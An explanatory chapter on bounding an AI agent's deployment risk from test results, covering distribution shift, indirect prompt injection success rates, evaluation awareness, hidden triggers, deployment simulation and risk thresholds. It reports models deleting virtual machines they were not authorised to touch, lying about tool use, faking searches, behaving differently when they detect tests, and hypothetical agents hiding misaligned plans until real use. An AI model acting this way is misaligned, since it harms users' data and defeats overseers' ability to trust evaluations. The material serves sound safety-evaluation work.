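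High-quality test data can be scarce, especially in medicine. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore study how to reuse one test set safely. Their procedures tell developers only whether a version passed, so the developers' possible choices form a tree in which each result leads to one of two next versions. Over 20 tests, the tree contains at most 2²⁰ − 1 versions, about a million. Dividing the 5% error level by that number raises the requirement to only 329 clean runs, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

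If the company stops at the first approval, only one branch of the tree matters, the one on which every earlier version failed. That branch contains only 20 versions, so 117 secret tasks are enough. The table compares the options for a total error level of 5%.

| How the company tests up to 20 versions | Clean runs a version needs | Different test tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| All versions fixed in advance, any may pass | 117 | 117 |
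| One chosen version takes a fresh test | 59 | 59, plus those used to choose |
| Engineers study each failure, then use new tasks | 117 | up to 2,340 |
| Engineers learn only pass or fail, stop at first pass | 117 | 117 |
| Engineers learn only pass or fail, continue after a pass | 329 | 329 |

Engineers who learn only that a version failed cannot tell what to repair, so they need a separate set of development tasks that they may study freely. Feng and colleagues also lose less statistical power by passing an approved version's share of the error level on to later versions and by accounting for how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, this approved considerably more good updates than the simple division while still controlling the rate of bad approvals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a more general method for checking many successive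 hypotheses on one test set, but Feng and colleagues note that existing methods with such guarantees need immensely large datasets. A company with a few hundred test migrations is better off keeping some of them unseen until the final version is ready.

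## From the test to deployment

The bound on the migration agent's failure probability applies to the mix of tasks that the company tested. If backups share storage with the live database more often in real work than in the tests, the agent can destroy far more databases than the bound suggests, even though the bound is correct for the tested mix. To draw conclusions about deployment, the company also has to assume something about how much real tasks differ from the tested ones.

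### Two corrections for a different mix

Let P(x) be the share of task x in deployment, Q(x) its share in the tests, and f(x) the chance that the agent causes a catastrophe on it. Suppose that no task is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in the tests. Then P(x) is at most ρQ(x), and

$$p_{\text{deploy}} = \sum_x P(x)f(x) \le \rho\sum_x Q(x)f(x) = \rho\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

The company therefore multiplies its upper bound by ρ. With ρ = 3, the agent passes the 5% gate only if the bound from testing is at most 1.67%, which takes 179 clean runs instead of 59.

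The other correction uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the shares that the two mixes give to any group of tasks. Because f(x) lies between 0 and 1,

$$p_{\text{deploy}} - p_{\text{test}} = \sum_x \left(P(x)-Q(x)\right)f(x) \le \sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)}\left(P(x)-Q(x)\right) = d.$$

Here the company adds d to its bound, so it needs 99 clean runs if d is 2% and 299 if d is 4%. If d is 5%, the bound from testing would have to be zero, so no test record can pass the gate.

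If shared-storage migrations rise from 1% of the tests to 3% of the real work, ρ is 3 and d is 2%, so adding d raises the bound less than multiplying by ρ. If they rise from 20% to 60%, ρ is still 3 but d is 40%, and only multiplying by ρ gives a useful result. Adding d also works when the tests left out some tasks. If 2% of real migrations involve a storage system that no test included, ρ is infinite, but d is 2% as long as the rest of the mix matches. The correction counts all of those migrations as catastrophes.

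Both derivations use the same f(x) for testing and deployment. The description x must therefore include everything outside the agent that affects the result, such as the state of the servers, and the agent must behave the same way in deployment as it did in testing.

Vincent and colleagues use a more direct correction for robots tested in simulation. They assume that the failure probability rises by at most α between the simulator and the real world, and add α to the Clopper-Pearson bound. The rise can't exceed d and may be far smaller, since many differences between two mixes are harmless. In simulations with a four-legged robot, they varied the spread of its starting positions, and the bound kept its stated confidence whenever the rise stayed within α. Choosing α may be difficult, as they acknowledge, and an evaluator who can justify a small value already knows most of what she wanted to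 learn about deployment.

### Finding a value for ρ or d

The company can estimate ρ for the kinds of task it has thought of by counting how often each occurs. Suppose 1% of the tests involved shared storage and 6 of 200 customers on the waiting list use it. The best estimate of ρ for this group is 3, but the 95% upper bound on the group's share is 5.8%, so ρ could be almost 6. Counting one property at a time can also miss combinations. If shared storage and an old database version occur independently and each becomes three times as common, migrations with both become nine times as common.

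It is easier to show that d is large than that it is small. For any group of tasks, d is at least the difference between the group's share of the test tasks and its share of the real ones. An evaluator can find such a group by training a program to tell test tasks from real ones. If the program flags 60% of the test tasks and 10% of the real ones, d is at least about 50%. If it can't tell them apart, d could still be large, because a better program might succeed.

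Average measures of similarity are even less informative about rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study forecasts of the riskiest task among N deployment tasks. They construct test and deployment distributions that look almost identical by two common measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (relative entropy) and the Wasserstein distance. Yet the risk score that one task in N exceeds can be arbitrarily higher in deployment. They do this by giving much higher scores to only 2/N of the deployment tasks, which barely changes the averages. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the evaluator can allow for this difference by forecasting the worst of ρN tasks instead of N, although the forecast is still not a confidence bound.

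The company may do better to enforce a limit on how far deployment can differ from the tests than to estimate one. It could make the agent refuse any database version or storage system that was missing from the tests. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) shows that such a boundary can matter for robot policies with a 5% limit on violations. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and stayed below 4.5% when the objects or the type of task changed. Once the noise left the range used for calibration, the rate rose to 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating for somewhat more noise than the robot is expected to meet, for example up to 0.20 if the expected maximum is 0.15.

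### New tasks and imitation servers

Customers adjust their requests to what an agent can do, so an agent that does well on small databases will soon receive large ones. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and concluded that a useful evaluation should match both the distribution and the length of tasks in real use. The tasks also depend on who uses the agent. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treats tests based on its own employees' coding tasks as evidence about internal risk, because outside customers use the models differently.

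The same system card describes a failure that tests on a well-ordered server would probably not reveal. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed their processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. If every machine named in a test exists, the situation that led to this mistake has a test share of zero.

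The migration company faces the same problem with copies of its servers. A copy may contain all the customer's data but none of the traffic that arrives during the move, and its backup service may never time out. More tests on the copy only make the estimate of the agent's performance there more precise.

### People who search for failures

Suppose a request that makes the agent delete a database accounts for one in 100,000 requests from ordinary customers. An attacker who discovers it can send it every time and publish it for others to use. For that request ρ is then 100,000, so a bound from ordinary tasks is nearly useless against attackers.

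Someone other than the customer can attack the agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a text field in the database it is moving. This is called an indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, counted per query. If an attacker could make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The security company Gray Swan tested repeated attempts using a different set of 1,810 attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

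To make a deployment gate meaningful against attackers, an evaluator can count an entire attack, with a stated number of attempts, as one run and score it 1 if any attempt succeeds. The resulting bound covers attackers who resemble those in the test, but not more skilled attackers or those using techniques invented after the test.

### Updates to the policy

A bound for one version of an agent is not guaranteed to hold for the next, and the name may not show which version is running. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026 but kept the July versions in two of its products, Codex and Work. Changing the agent's instructions or tools alters f(x), just as new parameters do, so neither ρ nor d accounts for such changes.

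*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proposes a way to certify an unlimited series of updates. Developers train each candidate in a simulator, then use importance weights and a betting bound to test it on data that a safe baseline policy has collected in production. If the simulator is poor, they need more production data, but the guarantee is no weaker. The error levels of successive tests add up to a fixed total, which bounds the probability that any policy ever deployed breaks the safety limit. The method has the usual difficulty with importance weights when an agent issues hundreds of commands.

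### Policies that recognise a test

Even if the tests match the real tasks, an agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose the migration agent recognises 90% of its tests and never fails in them, but acts in the other 10% as it would in deployment. If recognition is independent of how dangerous a task is, the failure rate in testing is a tenth of the real one. The company then needs 598 clean runs to pass the 5% gate, and no number of runs would be enough if the agent recognised every test.

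Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. A score of 0.89 implies that the total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript is at least 53%.

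A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge, but OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days to test the model.

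A model may also behave worse in a test if it believes its actions have no consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source projects, often while considering that the environment might be fake. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks.

A model's written reasoning reveals its awareness of being tested only when the model mentions it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested in evaluations and in deployment, but warns that the absence of such mentions doesn't show the model is unaware. A simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined.

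### Triggers that no test contains

Suppose two migration agents behave identically on every task in the test mix. One never causes a catastrophe, while the other destroys the data whenever it encounters a trigger that never occurs in testing, such as a date after its release. Both agents are equally likely to produce any given test record, so any rule approves them equally often, whether the company performs 59 runs or 59 million. A rule that approves the harmless agent 95% of the time also approves the dangerous one 95% of the time.

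If the trigger appears in 10% of real migrations, a valid 95% bound on the deployment risk must be at least 10% in 95% of tests of the dangerous agent. The bound must be just as high for the harmless agent, since the two agents' test records look the same. A company that can't rule out that every real migration contains the trigger must use a bound of 100%.

Schwarzer and Niekum give a formula that includes this case. If a dangerous kind of task has a share a in testing and b in deployment, the chance that m tests miss it and N deployment tasks include it is

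$$(1-a)^m\left[1-(1-b)^N\right].$$

If a trigger appears in one test task in 100,000 but one real task in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will miss it and it will then appear within 10,000 deployment tasks. If the trigger never appears in test tasks, running more tests does not reduce the risk of missing it.

Such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. An agent might mishandle the first migration that runs over the end of February in a leap year, or the first one that fills a disk. Developers can add the triggers they think of to the test mix, and they can block some from reaching the agent. For the rest, they need other evidence, such as knowledge of the agent's internal workings. An agent that recognises every test and misbehaves only in real use is the hardest case, because no test can include its trigger.

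### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Developers who have released earlier models can check how well their test results carry over to deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real conversations with an older model after a random user message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and grader models counted instances of known kinds. After release, the same graders scored real conversations with the new model.

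The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the release data used to check them.

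The table gives some of the results, per 100,000 replies. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
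| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted a large fall but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000. The model would have passed a gate with a threshold of 5 per 100,000, even though its real rate was seven times the threshold.

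Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error of the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times larger.

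The registered tests were less favourable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. It beat forecasts based on the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the results. The audit after release was consistent with a third prediction, that no new kind of misbehaviour would be common enough to detect.

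### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. They then measured the effect of the different conversations by comparing these replays with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that served real users, which they say they have since fixed.

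This suggests that for consecutive chat models, a changing mix of users affects the forecasts less than an imperfect copy of the system does. This may not hold for a bigger change, such as a model with new tools. Older conversations make the forecasts worse. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

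Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones, and would be wrong 50% of the time if the imitation were perfect. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI reports 42.6% for later simulations with GPT-6 Astra.

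Replayed conversations also look much less like evaluations than traditional tests do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For each group of traditional tests in the study by Williams and colleagues, the share was 98.9% to 100%. The similar figures for real and simulated conversations are encouraging, but they don't rule out a difference. Li and colleagues found that conversations keep traces of the model that wrote them even after another model rewrites up to the last nine messages. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic, though several other models had produced that traffic.

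### What a forecast check adds to a bound

Checking forecasts after release measures how much risk changed between test and use, which testing alone cannot do. A company could use a record of these checks to choose α or ρ. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the largest underestimate in absolute terms was 0.2 percentage points, for fabricated facts. If the risk of database loss were underestimated by the same amount, the migration agent would need 61 clean runs instead of 59. The largest underestimate as a ratio was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. Taking ρ = 21 would raise the requirement to 1,257 runs. The two corrections differ so much because these misbehaviours are all rare, which can make a small absolute error a large ratio. An error of 0.2 points hardly matters at a threshold of 5%, but it is 200 times a threshold of one in 100,000.

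These numbers come from single chat replies, so the migration company would have to build its own record. It could forecast how often each new agent deletes a database without checking the backup, then compare the forecast with the logs after release. Such deletions should be common enough to count. The record would still be biased, because the company sees real results only for agents it approved, and an agent is more likely to be approved if its forecast is too low. Agents whose forecasts are too high may never run. The company would also have to keep its test unchanged until it checks the forecasts. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation in the meantime.

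Neither the forecast nor the check covers very rare failures. OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. For new kinds of misbehaviour after release, the registered detection level was 0.00286%, the rate at which 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average and have only a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the total chance of missing one is at most 5%. This assumes that the audit finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success, in which the audit picked out calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

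Suppose a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations will probably contain no cases, and neither will 700,000 real conversations after release. The forecast would then match the check, but it would most likely match even if deployment had doubled the risk. Accuracy on common misbehaviour can't show that the forecast is right about catastrophes, since a forecast may be right about lying and wrong about calculator hacking in the same model. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as rare-event estimators do, but they note that this would also fail if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

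In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks and found 34 actions in its second-highest severity category, which includes deleting cloud data without approval. It found none in the highest category, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The 95% upper bound is about 0.08% for the two categories combined, far below a 5% gate, and 0.0055% for the highest category alone. Both bounds depend on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and they apply to the last turn of simulated tasks by OpenAI's staff. A model with a broader misaligned plan would have good reason not to act on it until it was given a real task.

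## What a threshold of five percent permits

The migration gate limits the risk of one task, but the company will use the agent for many. Suppose each migration has a 5% chance of failure, the highest the gate accepts, and failures are independent. The agent then has a 99.4% chance of destroying at least one customer's data in its first 100 migrations, and the company should expect about 50 losses in 1,000.

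### From one task to a whole deployment

An agent's exposure, N, is the number of tasks it will perform in deployment over a stated period. With independent failures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep this chance at or below a total risk R, the company needs a threshold per task of

$$\varepsilon = 1-(1-R)^{1/N}.$$

For a total risk of 5% over 1,000 migrations, the threshold is about 0.005%. The formula for a clean record then gives the number of test runs:

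$$n \ge N\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-R))}.$$

The table shows the results when R and δ are both 5%.

| Exposure (tasks) | Chance of a catastrophe at 5% per task | Threshold per task for a total risk of 5% | Clean runs needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% | 585 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.051% | 5,841 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0051% | 58,404 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0000051% | 58.4 million |

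The company has to test about 58 migrations for every one the agent will perform. Even if it would accept a 50% chance of losing someone's data, it needs more than four tests per deployed migration. If it tests only as many migrations as the agent will later perform, and none fails, its upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in deployment is 95%, however many migrations there are.

A threshold also means little without its unit. For an agent that issues 200 commands per migration, a 5% risk per migration is about 0.026% per command, which sounds much safer but describes the same agent. The total risk also depends on how many companies are counted. If 20 companies each keep their total risk at 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them loses a customer's data. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for advanced AI, where discussions often focus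 on one company's risk management although society accepts the combined risk from all companies.

### Common causes

Even if failures in deployment aren't independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most Np, the sum of the risks of the separate tasks. A threshold of R/N therefore limits the total risk to R however the failures are related. For 1,000 migrations, using this threshold instead of one that assumes independence raises the number of clean runs required only from 58,404 to 59,914. But it doesn't limit how many customers lose their data at once.

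Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of the agent on the same night. Each copy migrates one customer, with a 5% chance of destroying that customer's data. If the copies fail independently, usually between 35 and 65 customers will lose their data. Now suppose the copies fail only if they receive a faulty update, which has a 5% chance of reaching all of them. Then all 1,000 customers lose their data on 5% of nights, and none do on the rest. The expected number of losses is 50 in both cases, and each customer faces the same 5% risk. But the company may be able to compensate 50 customers, while compensating 1,000 at once could bankrupt it.

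The faulty update even looks better when judged by the chance of at least one loss, which is 5% instead of nearly 100%. It is also easier to miss in testing. If the company runs all 59 tests on one night with one update, it observes the common cause only once, and the agent passes 95% of the time. To bound the risk from updates at 5%, the company would need clean tests of 59 independently drawn updates. It may be more practical to migrate 50 customers at a time and check their data before continuing, which limits the damage from a bad update to 50 customers.

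A limit on the expected number of victims cannot distinguish the two cases either. US rules for commercial rocket launches set such a limit at 0.0001 expected casualties among the public per launch, alongside other criteria. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on the risk to an individual from limits on events that kill many people. The UK's nuclear regulator uses both kinds. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, its basic safety level is one in 100,000 per year, and its objective is one in 10 million per year. The migration company could set one limit for losing a single customer's data and a much stricter one for losing a hundred customers' data in a day.

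### Deriving a threshold from costs and benefits

The 5% in the example came from nowhere in particular. One way to justify such a figure is to compare the expected loss with the benefit. Let b be the money saved by using the agent for a migration instead of an engineer, and let L be the cost of losing the customer's data. If engineers never lose data, the agent is worth using on average when pL is less than b, so the threshold is

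$$\varepsilon = \frac{b}{L}.$$

If the agent saves $500 and a lost database costs $10,000, the threshold is 5%. If the database belongs to a hospital and losing it costs $1 million, the threshold is 0.05%, and showing that the agent meets it takes 5,990 clean runs. A single threshold for all customers makes sense only if their losses are similar.

Engineers also lose data in some migrations, so the company has to compare the agent's failure rate with theirs. If engineers fail in a fraction q of migrations, the threshold becomes q + b/L. When a failure costs $1 million and engineers fail 0.1% of the time, the agent may fail in up to 0.15% of migrations.

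The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the company pays only $2,000 in compensation for a database worth $10,000, it can justify a threshold of 25% by counting only its own losses, while the customers bear most of the damage. This is a good reason not to let the company choose the threshold alone.

An agent exactly at the break-even threshold brings no net benefit, so the threshold is the most risk the company should accept, rather than a level to aim for. British safety law similarly requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", an approach Koessler and colleagues also discuss for AI. Suppose an agent with a 4% failure probability passes the gate, and a backup costing $20 per migration would halve the risk. If a failure loses $10,000, the backup reduces the expected loss by $200 per migration, so the company should add it even though the agent has already passed.

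The calculation becomes unreliable when a loss is irreversible. Suppose each migration has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that would cost the company all its assets, worth $4 million. The expected loss is $400 per migration, less than the $500 benefit, so the agent appears worth using. But the company has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 migrations, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000, and once bankrupt it cannot earn back its losses on later migrations. A better calculation would include in L all the profits the company could have made later, which lowers the threshold.

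Losses without an upper limit are worse, because the average may not exist. Suppose the chance of a loss above $1 million is one in 10,000, the chance of a loss above $2 million is one in 20,000, and the chance keeps halving each time the amount doubles. Losses between $1 million and $2 million add about $69 to the expected loss, and each further doubling adds the same amount. If the benefit is $500, the decision depends on the largest loss the company counts. The agent is worth using if the company counts losses up to $128 million, but not if it counts losses up to $256 million.

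Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss the extreme case of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Some people consider this loss almost infinitely large because it would prevent all future lives. Any probability above zero then outweighs every ordinary benefit, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. The threshold b/L would be practically zero, and no amount of testing could meet it.

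### Thresholds in aviation, nuclear power and plant safety

Other industries have had numerical limits for decades, but their units differ so much that the figures are hard to compare. The table lists some of these limits next to the migration gate.

| System | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Aircraft system | Major failure | 1 in 100,000 | flight-hour |
| Aircraft system | Hazardous failure | 1 in 10 million | flight-hour |
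| Aircraft system | Catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | flight-hour |
| US nuclear reactor | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year |
| Emergency shutdown, integrity level 1 | Failure to act when needed | 1 in 10 | demand |
| Emergency shutdown, integrity level 4 | Failure to act when needed | 1 in 10,000 | demand |
| Continuous control, integrity level 4 | Dangerous failure | 1 in 100 million | hour |
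| Migration agent | Customer data lost beyond recovery | 1 in 20 | migration |

The aviation figures come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A catastrophic failure kills at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and a major one may cause physical distress or injuries. The limits apply to each type of failure separately, and the FAA treats them as orders of magnitude, so a calculated risk of three in a billion may still be acceptable for a catastrophic failure.

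The figure of one in a billion goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of one in 10 million flight-hours for all system failures. The authority then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. A company that used the same figure for its AI agent would also copy these assumptions about accident rates and the number of ways to fail.

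The FAA also limits how far manufacturers can average the risk. If a failure matters only during a particular phase of flight, such as landing, they should calculate its probability per flight rather than spread the risk over the hours spent cruising. The migration company could apply the same principle by requiring the agent to meet the threshold separately for customers with shared-storage backups.

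The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. Core damage means that the fuel overheats badly, which need not harm the public if the containment building holds. If 400 reactors were exactly at this benchmark, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 4% each year and 63% over 25 years. The exposure calculation is the same as for the migration agent.

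The safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. At the lowest level, a system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency may fail in 1% to 10% of emergencies. A failure probability of 5% lies in this range, but the standard uses these figures for systems needed no more than once a year. At 5%, such a system would fail in an emergency at most once every 20 years on average. The migration agent could cause a catastrophe in any task, so a 5% probability per task means about 50 catastrophes a year at 1,000 tasks a year.

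### How engineers support figures they cannot test

Aircraft are certified without 3 billion hours of test flights because engineers can calculate the risk of a rare accident from the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure. In one of the FAA's examples, an accident requires two failures. The first may go unnoticed, but frequent checks keep the chance that it is present below one in 1,000. The second happens at most once in a million flight-hours. If the two are independent, the probability of both is below one in a billion per flight-hour.

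The calculation is wrong if one cause can produce both failures. Reliability engineers often describe this risk with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect all similar components at once. Suppose two backup systems each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If the beta factor is 10%, they fail together about 0.11% of the time. Almost all of these joint failures come from a common cause, so adding more backups of the same kind would barely help.

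The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. Its definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent. Two AI agents built on the same language model would probably count as one component by this standard.

Failure rates are also of little use for mistakes in software and design. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on development assurance, a set of rules for specifying, reviewing and checking the system. The rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so manufacturers have to show that the warnings are clear and that the crew can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough for approval if experience shows that the failure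 can happen.

The migration company can use the same approach for the servers around its agent. Suppose the agent deletes a live database in at most 5% of migrations, and an independent backup fails to restore in at most 0.1% of cases. The chance of losing the data in a migration is then at most 0.005%, which keeps the total risk over 1,000 migrations to at most 5%. To establish both limits with 95% confidence overall, the company needs 72 test migrations without a deletion and 3,688 successful restorations. Establishing the 0.005% limit by testing the whole system would take almost 60,000 runs without data loss. Multiplying the separate limits is valid only if the agent cannot access the backups, unlike the agent in the PocketOS incident, and is no more likely to delete a database when its backup is faulty.

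*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which rule out certain events by design. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for advanced AI but note that the deterministic part is difficult. Developers don't assemble a neural network from parts whose functions they know, so they can't use its design to show which failures are impossible. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems with provable properties. Access controls and separate backups already offer some guarantees of this kind, but only for harms that the agent can cause through the systems they protect.

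### Numerical thresholds for advanced AI

Most proposals for advanced AI concern harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the risk depends on users and attackers as well as on the model. Koessler and colleagues give the example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They contrast such risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. A capability threshold might require extra safeguards once a model can find and exploit serious software flaws by itself.

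Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm, but they are harder to evaluate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, at least until they become more reliable. The migration gate instead turns the bound into an automatic decision. This is easier to defend because testers can repeat a migration hundreds of times and count the failures, which they cannot do with a wave of cybercrime.

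Caputo and colleagues favour quantitative tiers wherever the estimates are good enough. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They consider cybersecurity promising for this approach because organisations already record attacks, and smaller incidents are likely to appear before larger ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate. When the margins of error are too large, they suggest describing a set of harmful scenarios and assigning tiers according to how much of each scenario has become real. They would also weigh the benefits of releasing a system against its risks, but think that neither can yet be measured well enough.

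The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports similar doubts from a discussion at the AI Action Summit, whose participants included representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants warned against copying those industries' limits, because advanced AI systems keep changing and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This reply has some force, but nuclear engineers could base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have no close equivalent inside a neural network. Participants also pointed out that a precise probability can hide the value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

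Experts agree more about who should set thresholds than about how to set them. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to respond to 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking. There was no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold, such as by weighing costs and benefits or comparing with other industries. No question directly addressed whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have implied that thresholds are suitable.

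The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models must define risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

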